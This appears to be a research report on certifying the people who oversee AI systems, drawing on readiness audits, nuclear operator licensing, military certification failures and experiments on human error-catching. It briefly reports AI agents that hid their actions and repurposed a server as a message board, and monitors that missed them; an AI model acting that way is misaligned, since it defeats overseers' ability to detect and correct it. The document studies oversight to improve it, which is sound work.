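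GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) adds that the Missile Defense Agency was testing the interceptor with simulations that didn't fully represent how the military would use it. Everstine reports in *MDA's Risky Approach To NGI Could Drive Cost Hikes, Delays, GAO Says* that the program was on track to start product development that year, but that costs had risen as the agency put its schedule first.

The stricter requirement may well have helped. A GAO official later told lawmakers that the agency had taken steps to reduce the program's risk, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI*. But the agency also accepted more risk elsewhere in the same program, and it was less careful in its work against hypersonic weapons, where GAO found that it had not taken the steps needed to reduce risk and ensure proper oversight.

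### What makes an audit effective

An audit needs accurate findings and someone who will act on them. Officials approved Future Combat Systems despite the Army's low ratings, so better assessors would hardly have helped. The Navy left technologies off its list for the Columbia submarines, so even a strict decision-maker would have had incomplete information.

Accurate findings depend at least as much on access as on independence. The Department of Defense's *Independent Technical Risk Assessment Execution Guidance* (2020) makes the services responsible for giving assessors technical information and arranging visits to test centers and contractors' sites. An assessor who saw only a summary of the Army's network tests might learn that the network had passed without learning that it had passed with 30 radios, which the detailed records would show.

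Dissent is most useful when it reaches people outside the program. Inside the Pentagon, a disagreement goes with the report to senior officials who may share the manager's wish to proceed. GAO publishes many of its findings, so members of Congress and reporters can ask why a department ignored them. Publication can't force a department to change its plans, but it makes findings harder to override quietly.

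Requiring a plan to address each shortfall should also help. GAO's template for such a plan covers the work needed to reach the target level, its cost and schedule, and possible backup technologies. The Department of Defense's guidebook adds "off-ramps", the exits a program will take if results fall short at a critical milestone. Without them, a plan can be little more than a promise to try harder. NASA and the Department of Energy have guidance on these plans, but the Department of Defense acknowledges that it has no codified policy on them.

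The power to refuse is probably the most important condition, and GAO doesn't have it. GAO was holding Future Combat Systems to level 7 in 2008 and still recommended that level for the start of system development in 2020, but the department's legal requirement stayed at level 6 throughout, and Congress then loosened it. Members of Congress sometimes try to turn GAO's advice into law. A House defense bill for fiscal 2027, listed by the U.S. Congress, has separate sections on implementing GAO recommendations about the F-35 fighter's technical data and its contractors' incentive fees, which suggests that the department had not already done what GAO recommended.

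Departments sometimes follow auditors' recommendations. GAO recommended readiness levels in 1999, and the Department of Defense formally endorsed them in 2001. Persuading an organization to adopt a scale may be easier than persuading it to accept a result it dislikes.

### Auditing people

An auditor of AI overseers could copy much of this. Before a drill, the auditor and the company could agree on what would count as a pass. The company could list every role that keeps the system within its limits and explain any omissions. The auditor could then read the alert logs and the responders' messages instead of relying on a manager's account of them. If the night shift failed, the company would have to produce a plan with a retest date and a backup in the meantime, such as automatically halting runs overnight. The auditor could also keep GAO's separation of informal assessments from formal ones,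 because staff may be more willing to reveal their mistakes in a practice drill if nobody's job depends on the result.

Other parts of the method assume that the thing under test is a machine. A successful prototype is evidence about every unit built to the same design, but one reviewer's success is only weak evidence about another reviewer. If the best responder resigns, the team's rating may be wrong the next day. Skills also fade when people don't use them, and an incident responder may go months without a real emergency.

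Human reviewers are harder to observe than equipment. GAO's assessors can watch a detector without changing how it performs, but a reviewer who knows that an auditor is watching may read every transcript twice, then go back to skimming when the audit ends. The auditor could test without warning, but the reviewer learns from each test what tests look like, so the same case may not work a second time.

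## Do existing human readiness scales measure people or machines?

The best-developed human readiness scale, the human readiness level (HRL), rates from 1 to 9 how ready a technology is for people to use safely and effectively. Because it rates the technology rather than its users, it avoids the difficulties of auditing people. Researchers have since tried to extend the idea to AI. One of their proposals uses "human readiness" to mean the operators' own preparedness, but it is only a sketch.

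### The nine levels

Engineers sometimes build a system and discover very late that people can't use it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army technology whose developers analyzed soldiers' tasks incompletely, did not require that a soldier be able to carry it, and failed to consider the users' mental and physical abilities.

Judi See, a systems engineer at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, led an effort to catch such problems earlier. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* reports that more than 30 experts worked on the scale and designed it to match technology readiness levels step for step. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body for people who study how humans and equipment work together, turned it into a formal standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021, which the American National Standards Institute approved in September 2021.

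The table shortens the wording that Steelman and Handley, in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, give for each level.

| Level | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Studied the relevant human abilities and behavior |
| 2 | Defined concepts and design guidelines that take account of them |
| 3 | Set requirements for how people will work with the technology |
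| 4 | Tried out parts of the design with models and partial tests |
| 5 | Tested prototypes in realistic simulations of parts of the job |
| 6 | Completed the human side of the design and demonstrated it in a faithful simulation or a real setting |
| 7 | Tested it in its operating environment with representative users |
| 8 | Tested and approved the completed system in real operations |
| 9 | Put it into regular use and kept monitoring how people perform with it |

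As with technology readiness, the tests become more realistic at each level, but here the test users have to become more realistic too. Early on, developers can use college students or their own colleagues. HFES (2023) proposed wording to make clear that such substitutes are no longer acceptable from level 5. If the technology were a tool for reviewing flagged AI transcripts, the engineers who wrote it could not then stand in for the contractors who would use it at night.

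### Questions and evidence

Human factors specialists assign the rating by working through a list of questions for each level. HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) suggests more than a dozen for level 8. They include whether representative users have tried the full range of tasks, including emergencies, whether the written procedures work, and whether users meet the performance targets. Developers may also provoke errors to see whether the problem-reporting system catches them and someone follows up.

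The specialists decide which questions are relevant, and the developers have to document the answers. For level 8, the evidence includes performance data, test reports and a record of how the developers resolved any remaining problems.

The standard has no general pass mark. Each program chooses its own measures, such as accuracy, response time or workload, and qualified specialists judge whether the results are satisfactory. The standard also doesn't specify a process for producing the data. Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, notes that the standard relies on an organization's existing policies.

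A scale that covers both helmet displays and office software needs some flexibility. But a specialist under pressure could use that flexibility to dismiss an awkward question as irrelevant, much as someone could leave a troublesome technology off a short list of critical ones.

### When the technology gets ahead of its users

HFES recommends that a program's human and technology readiness levels rise together, and it classifies the risk when they don't. Up to technology level 5, the risk is moderate if human readiness is one level behind, high if it is two behind, and very high beyond that. The thresholds then get stricter, and by technology level 8 a gap of one level is a high risk and a gap of two is very high.

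Suppose the power line detector for helicopters has reached technology level 8, but pilots have tried its warning display only in a full simulator, which puts it at human level 6. If pilots turn out to confuse the warning with another alarm, the engineers will struggle to change the display because the design is frozen. See says that at this point "what you're left to do is train the user."

Early in development, human readiness can safely be a level or two ahead of technology readiness, for example when users try out a mock-up before the software is written. But human readiness can't reach level 7 until there is working hardware and software to test.

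The risk bands seem reasonable, but HFES bases them on an argument about when changes become expensive. It doesn't support the boundaries with results from past programs, so there is no equivalent of the NASA figures that link technology levels to delays.

### A good tool with untrained reviewers

HFES states that the standard does not cover the current physical or mental readiness of the people who will use a technology.

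An AI company builds a console for reviewing flagged agent activity. It shows what the agent tried to do, what the monitor flagged and whether another team has seen something similar. Twenty trained reviewers test the console on live shifts and catch 90 of 100 seeded cases, known failures that the company hid among their ordinary work. Specialists rate the console at human readiness level 8.

Flags then triple, and the company hires 40 contractors. It gives them a login and a one-page guide, and they catch 55 of the next 100 seeded cases. The console is as good as before, so it keeps its level 8. That rating is correct, but a manager who cites it as evidence that the reviewers are ready is making a serious mistake.

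The standard does cover training and staffing. At level 3, developers estimate how many people the system will need and what skills they must have. At level 8, they test whether the training works, and at level 9, specialists keep checking refresher courses and changes in users' skills. A company that followed all this would probably notice what had happened with the contractors. But the rating wouldn't fall, because under HFES's guidance a system stays at level 9 as long as it is in use.

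If excellent reviewers miss cases because the console hides the agent's earlier commands, the company should fix the console, since more training will help only a little. A single score for the tool and its users would not show which of the two had failed.

The standard comes closest to measuring people when the product is a training course. One of HFES's examples is a leadership course for new Army officers. At level 7, the developers compare officers who took the course with a control group, and at level 8 they check whether graduates use their new skills in other work. An AI company could test a course for incident responders in the same way. The result would show how much the course helps on average, but not whether the responder on call learned anything from it.

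### The Defense Department's adoption

Congress used the 2025 annual defense act to require the Department of Defense to review the standard and report the human readiness levels of all its major programs, according to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). HFES had campaigned for this for several years.

The department adopted the standard on August 1, 2025. Chris DeLuca, who oversees specialty engineering at the department's research and engineering office, said in the office's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) that the department had never been able to measure and communicate how mature the human side of a program was. The department also expected developers to catch problems such as those with weight and layout while they were still cheap to fix, which would reduce human error once a system was in use.

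These are good reasons for rating equipment. However, the announcement sets no minimum level and doesn't require a program to stop if its human readiness falls behind, so for now the scale is only a way to report problems.

By June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration was deciding how to use the standard, and See was collecting suggestions for a possible update later in the year. A human factors engineer who had applied the scale to four Army artillery software programs told Sandia that it helps validate human performance before a system reaches the battlefield. Her firsthand account is useful, but it doesn't show how the programs would have fared without the scale.

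### Two extensions to AI

*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) keeps the nine levels but gives each one two exit criteria, one technical and one social. Handley helped write the original standard. The paper's example is a machine learning model that reads records of equipment failures and ranks repair jobs by urgency. To pass level 5, the model's rankings have to agree with experts' judgments in a simulation, and maintenance staff have to try prioritizing jobs with the model's help and not be baffled by it.

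The example is an illustration. Yalim and Handley describe what developers would do at each level but report no error rates or comparisons, and they say that the whole framework still needs solid evidence that it reduces mistakes or saves money. They are frank about other limits too:

- Developers keep retraining AI models, so an old rating may not apply to the new version, and nobody has defined how large an update must be to require a new assessment.
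- Many of the social criteria, such as whether users trust a model the right amount, have no standard measure.
- Operators may grow complacent with a mature system in ways that the planned checks miss.
- Generative AI is so unpredictable that the framework "may require fundamental rethinking".

The last of these matters most for frontier models, which are generative. The social criteria also mostly concern how well a tool suits its users in general, so, like the original standard, they don't assess whether a particular team is any good.

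In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose assessing people as well as technology. They would judge military AI on five criteria: whether it pursues the goals its commanders intend, whether tests justify confidence in it, how well the organization governs it, the quality of its data, and human readiness. They define human readiness as the preparedness of the operators, commanders and support staff who work with the system.

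Browne and Bailey also call this criterion a "Human Readiness Level", so the name now refers to two different things. After the contractors arrived, the console in the earlier example would keep its level 8 under the HFES standard, but the company's human readiness would fall under Browne and Bailey's definition.

Browne and Bailey ask questions that suit overseers well. They ask whether users know how the system fails, whether there is an agreed procedure for supervising it, and whether people are ready and empowered to shut it down if it does something strange. If people aren't ready and empowered to do that, Browne and Bailey would not call the system fully ready.

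The suggested measurements are less convincing. They include the percentage of operators who have qualified, hours of training, surveys of users' understanding, and performance in simulated exercises. Only the exercises directly test whether someone can do the job. A reviewer can sit through 20 hours of training, say in a survey that they understand the model's weaknesses, and still approve a malicious command.

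Browne and Bailey argue that their framework is feasible because the military already has simulators, training programs and test teams. But they don't apply it to a real system, rate a real team or define any steps for their human readiness "level". They acknowledge that the assessment can be subjective and that operators often can't train fully until a system is nearly finished. They would therefore accept a minimum at first deployment, such as trained key staff and basic procedures, and raise readiness during early use. This may be tolerable for a tool that suggests supply routes, but it is riskier for an AI agent that can break into other organizations' systems in its first week.

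### A maturity model for supervision

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) offers a scale for organizations, a five-level maturity model adapted from one part of Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model. The paper uses "supervision" to cover both control, which aims to prevent failures, and oversight, which mostly detects and corrects them.

At level 1, a team hasn't defined its risks and doesn't measure whether its controls address them. At level 3, it has correctly and publicly matched its risks to methods of supervision, but it doesn't monitor every important risk. At level 5, it has safeguards for all the appropriate risks, publishes them before any deployment, even an internal one, and watches for new risks.

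Most of this concerns planning and documentation. Elsewhere in the paper, Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom and fading skills among the ways human control fails, and they insist that just having a person involved proves nothing. But none of the five levels specifies how many failures the reviewers must catch, so a company with excellent public documents and exhausted reviewers could score well.

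Manheim and Homewood also suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation when no better measure is available. Coverage is the new element. In the earlier example, a monitor, reviewers and responders together stopped about 68 dangerous actions in 100. If the company monitored only 80% of those actions, the figure would fall to about 55.

The coverage rate is particularly useful. It was zero for OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning on the ExploitGym tests. Manheim and Homewood don't try the measure on real data, and they say that oversight metrics are still rudimentary. They also warn that meaningful supervision of some systems may not be possible.

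### What an overseer scale could reuse

AI companies could use the HFES testing rules almost unchanged. They could test the people who will do the job, include emergencies in the tests, and decide beforehand what evidence they need. The level 3 question about whether developers have worked out what information different teams need to share also fits surprisingly well. Answering it honestly might have exposed the gap at OpenAI between the staff who saw the agents' message board in May and the leaders who didn't know about it in July.

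The nine levels would transfer badly to people, because most of them describe stages of product design, such as the mock-up, that an incident responder doesn't go through. A team's rating would also need an expiry date, which level 9 doesn't have. It would make more sense to keep the HFES scale for the console and rate the reviewers separately, using Browne and Bailey's definition and measured results from exercises.

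The warning about gaps is also worth adopting, because a model can become much more capable while its overseers stay the same. HFES's risk bands would not help measure that gap, since they assume two scales with nine matching steps, and capability thresholds have no such steps.

AI companies would have trouble with Browne and Bailey's timing problem. OpenAI had almost four weeks between its first public warning about Astra's cyber abilities and the general release, which is probably long enough to run some drills with the model itself. But its staff were already using Astra before that warning, so the people overseeing this internal use would have needed to practice on an earlier model.

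## How do other fields certify operators, and how have those certificates failed?

The US government licenses commercial nuclear reactor operators individually, after watching each one handle emergencies in a simulator. The US armed forces also certify people and crews for dangerous work, with less reliable results. Navy crews in Japan kept sailing after their certificates had expired, Air Force missile officers cheated on a test they could apparently have passed honestly, and Army officers reported training that never took place. An AI company certifying its overseers would face many of the same problems.

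### Licensing a reactor operator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators and the senior operators who direct them. Applicants first complete the training program of the plant that will employ them. The plant must then request the licensing exam and provide evidence that they finished the training, according to rules reproduced on FindLaw.

The written part of the U.S. reactor operator licensing exam has 75 multiple-choice questions, and senior operators answer another 25, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024). The pass mark is 80%, according to NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, and senior operators also need 70% on their extra questions.

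The second part, the operating test, consists of a walkthrough of the plant and a demonstration in the plant's simulator. Applicants usually face three to five simulated scenarios, each with at least two "critical tasks", actions that the emergency response depends on, such as isolating a ruptured steam generator. Examiners and plant staff agree beforehand on what counts as failing each task. Applicants work as a crew, but examiners grade them individually.

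Plants write most of these exams themselves, about 93% of them in fiscal 2016 according to the NRC, but the regulator has to approve each one. The regulator itself also conducts and grades the walkthrough and the simulator test, which NRC (1998) called the most performance-based part of the exam.

The exam is specific to one plant because instruments differ between plants. A recent exam mistakenly used a stock question about what a thermocouple, a kind of temperature sensor, would display if its circuit broke. The stock answer assumed a simple circuit, but the plant's sensors used a more complex one and responded differently. An operator who had learned the stock answer could have misread the plant's instruments.

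After they are licensed, reactor operators must still complete a requalification program of no more than 24 months, with a comprehensive written exam, and pass an operating test every year, according to FindLaw. At research reactors and other reactors that don't generate power, they must also do the job for at least four hours each quarter, according to an NRC training presentation.

Applicants who fail have to apply again. They can ask to be excused from repeating a part they passed, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) leaves that decision to the NRC. They can also contest the result. About five applicants a year have recently asked for a formal review, and only one case in ten years has gone to a hearing.

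### What the pass rates show

Nearly everyone who takes the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) operator licensing exam passes. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013* reports 6,769 passes and 449 failures on first attempts between 2007 and 2022, a failure rate of about 6%. Applicants failed the written exam more than three times as often as the operating test. NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) reports that 97.1% of applicants passed overall and 99.7% passed the operating test from April 2022 to June 2024.

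These rates could mean that the exam is easy, or that plants train people well and don't put forward anyone who seems likely to fail. We can't tell which from a pass rate alone, so it would be a mistake to judge a test of AI overseers by how many people it fails.

The NRC's reviewers examined 14 operating tests closely and found two critical tasks that applicants apparently could not fail. In one, applicants would fail if they completed a certain step of the emergency procedure before doing the task, but the scenario made that order impossible. In the other, failure depended on instabilities that the simulator might not have been able to reproduce.

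Two is a small number for 14 tests, which would normally contain roughly 84 to 140 critical tasks. But the fault is hard to spot from the results, because a task that nobody can fail produces the same results as one that everybody has mastered. The reviewers recommended adding an explicit instruction that a task must be possible to fail.

The review doesn't examine whether operators who do well on the exam make fewer mistakes at work, which would be more useful to know. It does report that only six of the NRC's 466 inspection findings in 2023 were related to training. That is encouraging, although the count depends on which problems inspectors attribute to training. Licensed operators still make mistakes. During a reactor startup in December 2022, a control room crew withdrew the control rods too far and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast the reactor's power could rise.

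The Inspector General judged the NRC's oversight of the exam effective but found gaps in the written guidance, several of which concerned exceptions. For example, staff lacked adequate guidance on renewing the license of an operator who had an acceptable reason for missing a requirement, and some past decisions to excuse applicants from parts of the exam did not appear to have followed the rules.

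The system is also changing, with new rules for advanced reactors and a revision of the existing rules on operators' licenses (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026). Under the advanced-reactor rules on eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the company running the plant sets up its own exam program and decides what counts as a pass, subject to the NRC's approval. Public comments on the revision of the existing rules were due by November 9, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Records for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Licenses*. It is too early to say whether operators licensed under a company's own program will be as good as those licensed under the existing rules.

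### Expired certificates in Japan

In the first eight months of 2017, the US Navy had four serious accidents at sea, in which 17 sailors died. The destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship off Japan in June, and the USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore in August. Three of the four accidents involved ships based in Yokosuka, Japan.

Navy crews hold certifications in areas such as seamanship and air warfare, which expire unless renewed. Pendleton (2017), a GAO director, testified to the Senate in *Navy Readiness* that 7% of the warfare certifications for crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired by January 2015. By June 2017, 37% had expired, and more than two thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months. Defense Daily reported that Pendleton told a separate hearing that eight of the 11 ships had expired seamanship certifications.

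The crews had very little opportunity to renew their certificates. The Navy planned for cruisers and destroyers based in the United States to spend 26% of their time training. It scheduled no training time for those based in Japan, which were to spend 67% of their time deployed and the rest in maintenance. Their crews trained while at sea on other business or in short gaps between voyages, which Navy staff called "train on the margins". Some sailors across the fleet worked more than 100 hours a week.

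Letting a ship sail without a current certificate is in effect a waiver, whatever the paperwork. Once more than a third of the certificates had expired, the practice was clearly routine. Yet under the Navy's own readiness manual, ships based overseas were supposed to keep their training at the highest level because they might have to act at any time.

The problem was already known. GAO's figures came from the Navy's own data, and GAO had warned about the lack of training time in May 2015. The Department of Defense agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the schedules and reported later that year that it had drawn up new ones. In August 2017, officials admitted that the new schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review and that no ship was using them.

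The evidence does not establish that the expired certificates caused the collisions. When Pendleton testified, the Navy had not yet published its findings. Ships based in Japan made up about 8% of the fleet but had three of the four accidents. They also spent much more of their time deployed, and four accidents are too few to separate the effect of poor training from the effect of more time at sea. A crew can also remain skilled after its certificate expires. Still, the lack of current seamanship certification on eight ships was a good reason to test their crews before sending them back to sea.

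After the McCain collision, the head of the Navy ordered a pause in operations for all its fleets, and his deputy ordered a comprehensive review. GAO's *Navy and Marine Corps* (2018) found that the Navy had made significant progress in ensuring crews were trained to standard before they deployed. But the Navy had completed only 30% of its ship maintenance on time since fiscal 2012. Ships that leave the shipyard late have less time for training, so the pressure that produced the expired certificates remained.

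### Cheating on a test they could pass

In 2014, the missile launch officers who stood watch over nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%. In a Defense Department briefing transcript (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said that four officers had been at the center of a ring that shared test material by text message and photograph. The evidence of cheating covered November 2011 to November 2013.

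Air Force investigators discovered this by chance when they were looking into alleged drug use by a few officers and found test material on the officers' phones.

The number of officers implicated rose from 34 to 92 in January 2014 and to 100 by late March. Accounts differ on the final total partly because the cases moved between two sets of investigators. The main investigation reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79, including some against officers who had known about the cheating and not reported it. When the count was 92, the Air Force suspected only about 40 of cheating themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 Missileers Implicated in Cheating Scandal*. But the base had only about 200 missile officers, so almost half were suspected of cheating or of knowing about it and not reporting it.

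Wilson said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They cheated because their commanders wanted perfect scores and in some cases decided promotions by score alone.

A perfect score is much harder to get than a passing one, even for someone who knows the job. If an officer has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and the questions are independent, the officer will pass a 30-question test about 99% of the time but get a perfect score only 40% of the time (0.97^30 ≈ 0.40). The chance of perfect scores on all three tests in a month is about 6%, so an honest and very competent officer would fall short of what commanders wanted in nearly every month.

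The Air Force later made almost all its missile officers retake the test. Of the 472 who did, 95.6% passed, in line with past averages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. This broadly supports Wilson's claim, although officers retaking a test during a scandal had a strong reason to study, and the result covers the whole force rather than just the officers who had cheated.

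Nine commanders at Malmstrom lost their posts and the head of the missile wing resigned, although none of them had taken part in the cheating. The investigation, as quoted in the Observer-Reporter, found that leaders had demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of helping officers who might otherwise fall short.

The Air Force found no cheating at its other missile bases, but its search was weak because it relied on officers to volunteer information that could end their careers or their friends' careers. Investigators questioned groups of officers at those bases, and Wilson had every crew member asked about compromised tests. The investigators did not search phones there because the evidence from Malmstrom did not lead to other bases.

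Afterwards, the Air Force stopped recording scores and recorded only whether an officer had passed. Wilson also planned to evaluate crews on a 17-month cycle, as the Air Force does with pilots. Officers would take written tests, handle emergencies in a simulator and then have an evaluator watch them at work. He thought the old system had also spoiled training, because every simulator practice session had become an evaluation. Officers who feared that any error might count against them later had good reason to hide their weaknesses instead of working on them.

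### Reporting training that never happened

In the Army, the main problem was that units had more required training than time to do it. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 study that added up the training company commanders were supposed to provide. It came to 297 days a year, but they had only 256 days available. In 2012, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete everything the Army required of them in its deployment cycle.

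Few officers felt able to report that they hadn't finished, so Wong and Gerras, retired Army officers who worked at the Army War College, wanted to know what they reported instead. They talked with scores of officers, including captains at two bases, majors, Pentagon staff and former battalion and brigade commanders. Most discussions began with firm denials. After about 20 minutes, officers began to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then made admissions more freely.

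One captain described nine-man squads that chose their smartest member to take an online course nine times, so everyone would have a certificate. A company in a combat zone gathered its platoons around the radio, told the soldiers not to touch girls, and counted this as that quarter's sexual assault prevention training. Another captain reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he was sure they would all break down if he was told to move them.

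American units abroad rated the readiness of the local forces they worked with. A colonel explained that a new American unit would rate its partners poorly on arrival and well by the time it left. The next unit then marked them down again. The apparent progress seems to have depended largely on how long each American unit had been there.

The people who received these reports often knew they were unreliable. Several officers on the Army staff told Wong and Gerras that they didn't trust the compliance data, and one admitted that he had sent in unreliable data himself.

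Wong and Gerras did not choose their officers at random or count how many gave each answer, so their study can't establish what share of Army reports were false. They also chose which quotations to print. But officers of different ranks in different places described the same behavior, and the arithmetic makes it hard to see how a unit could have honestly reported full compliance. A 1970 War College study had already found inaccurate reporting to be "rampant".

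Some officers defended the practice by saying that they lied only about things that didn't matter. One pointed out that reports about casualties and contact with the enemy were prompt and accurate. This defense has some merit, because a commander who can't do everything ought to drop the least important things first. But the officers disagreed about what was important. Some saw no need to report a weapon fired by accident, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. One captain had falsified a report on a lieutenant's possible brain injury, changing how far the lieutenant had been from an explosion, so that the platoon would not lose its leader.

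An officer who reported 85% would look bad if all the others reported 100%. Wong and Gerras therefore recommend that senior leaders cut the list of requirements, check minor ones by sampling or audit instead of asking for a signature, and learn to be satisfied with 85% in some areas, which is almost exactly the level possible under the 2002 figures.

### When a certificate tracks skill

| | Evidence behind the certificate | Time to prepare | Cost of an honest bad result |
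|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | Written exam and a simulator test that the NRC grades | A full training program | A new application |
| Navy crews in Japan | Crew certifications with expiry dates | None scheduled | Apparently little, since ships sailed anyway |
| Missile officers | Monthly written tests and simulator sessions | Probably enough to pass | Worse chances of promotion |
| Army units | Unit reports and course certificates | 256 days for 297 days of training | Risk to the commander's career |

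Reactor operators must show they can do something close to the real job. The Army's certificates sometimes showed only that one member of a squad had finished a course. But realism isn't enough, because the missile officers at Malmstrom also had simulator sessions. The NRC neither employs the reactor operators it tests nor needs them to fill a shift, whereas the Malmstrom commanders who wanted perfect scores were also responsible for the crews and their careers.

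These cases provide little evidence on whether to add unannounced testing. The NRC publishes its exam schedule in advance. At Malmstrom, fresh questions would probably have helped more than a surprise date, since the officers were sharing answers. Surprise checks would have worked better in the Army. If one soldier had taken the course for all nine members of a squad, an inspector who quizzed one member at random would have had an eight-in-nine chance of picking someone who had never taken it.

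A certificate's expiry date has an effect only if the organization can manage without the people whose certificates have expired. The Navy was keeping about 100 ships deployed, as it had in the 1990s, although its fleet had shrunk from 333 to 277, so it could not easily have kept eight more in port. An AI company with only three people who can respond to incidents will be in the same position when one of them fails a test. It would need to train a fourth or be willing to stop its riskier runs when nobody qualified is on shift.

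The Navy kept honest records, perhaps partly because an expired certificate had so little effect. If every expired certificate had kept a ship in port, commanders would have had the same incentive as Army officers to report that everything was up to date. Making a certificate matter more can therefore make reporting less honest, much as pressure on officials to pass a weapon program can lead to generous technology ratings.

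The best solution is probably to separate the consequences for the work from those for the person. If a crew's certificate lapses, the ship should wait, but the commander should not suffer for reporting it. The requirement has to come with time to train, or commanders will be reporting failures they could not avoid.

### Reactors change slowly

Reactor licensing is the best model of the four, but it relies on a stability that AI companies lack. According to FindLaw, the NRC bases its written exam on a systematic analysis of the operator's job, the plant's safety analysis and procedures, and reports of past events. Engineers have spent decades cataloguing what can go wrong in a reactor. An exam for OpenAI's incident responders in early 2026 would probably not have covered agents that turned a software server into a message board.

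The NRC also has time to study its exams. It began reviewing the latest revision of its exam standards in 2022 and will keep collecting data until 2027. An AI company that tied its overseers' certificates to one model, as the NRC ties a license to one plant, would have to write new tests for each model it released. For most of the recent reactor exams, NRC staff recorded up to 283 hours of work on exam development alone.

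A reactor also doesn't disguise what it is doing, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Reactor exams test whether operators can diagnose a problem from their instruments, but not whether they can deal with a machine that hides its actions.

A nuclear plant can't cause a meltdown to train its operators, but an AI company can replay the logs of a real incident or let a real agent misbehave inside a sealed environment. Realistic tests should therefore be cheaper to produce for AI overseers than for plant operators, at least for kinds of misbehavior that someone has already seen.

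AI companies might also save time by splitting the exam. Until 2021 the NRC gave a separate test on the physics and components common to all reactors. It has since moved those questions into each plant's own exam. The change seems to have done no harm so far. On those questions, applicants who had taken the old test averaged 88% and those who hadn't averaged 86%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI company might still do better with the older arrangement, because the rules on who can stop a run and whom to call change much less often than the models do. Overseers could take a test on those rules once a year and a shorter test on each new model before they start to supervise it.

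## How well do people catch the errors of AI systems?

A certificate for overseers is useful only if a well-prepared person can do the job. In recent experiments, people checking the work of AI systems missed roughly half to four fifths of the errors and were often confident that nothing was wrong. Many organizations still depend on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

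### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

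About 85% of these results came from decision tasks, such as judging whether a hotel review was fake, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Most of the experiments used older predictive systems, so they provide little evidence about how well people read an agent's transcript. To be included, experiments also had to report how the person and the AI each performed alone, which excluded any task that only the two together could do.

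Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The margins of error for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tried. AI agents did nearly all the searching and reading for the update, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers, so a few mistakes probably remain.

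Both analyses measure overall performance, which can be a poor guide to the value of a safety check. Suppose an AI is right 95 times in 100, and a reviewer catches all five errors but wrongly overrules ten correct answers. Together they get 90 right, fewer than the AI alone. If the five errors were attacks on other companies, the reviewer would still be well worth having.

### How many errors get through?

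Counting the errors that people caught is more useful, and four experiments make this possible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company read the record of an agent's work on the web and judge whether the agent's answer was correct.

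In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question an AI model they knew was usually right. In the fourth experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results.

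| Reviewers | What they checked | How often the AI was wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 programmers | Code | Two thirds of tasks, half of them silently | 39% of silent defects (28 of 71) |
| 12 technology employees | Records of web tasks | Half | 54% (26 of 48) |
| 192 online participants | Answers to hard questions | A quarter | 38% (72 of 192) |
| 27 radiologists | Mammogram ratings | 12 of 50 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

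Grunde-McLaughlin's team doesn't report the count in the second row, but the published averages imply it. They also imply that the employees rejected only two of 48 correct answers, so their main mistake was accepting the agent's wrong ones. Someone tossing a coin would have caught about as many errors, but would also have rejected half the correct answers.

The 38% in the third row somewhat overstates how well people catch errors. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model itself argued for the right answer once the participant asked about it. People got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, in only 40 of the 72.

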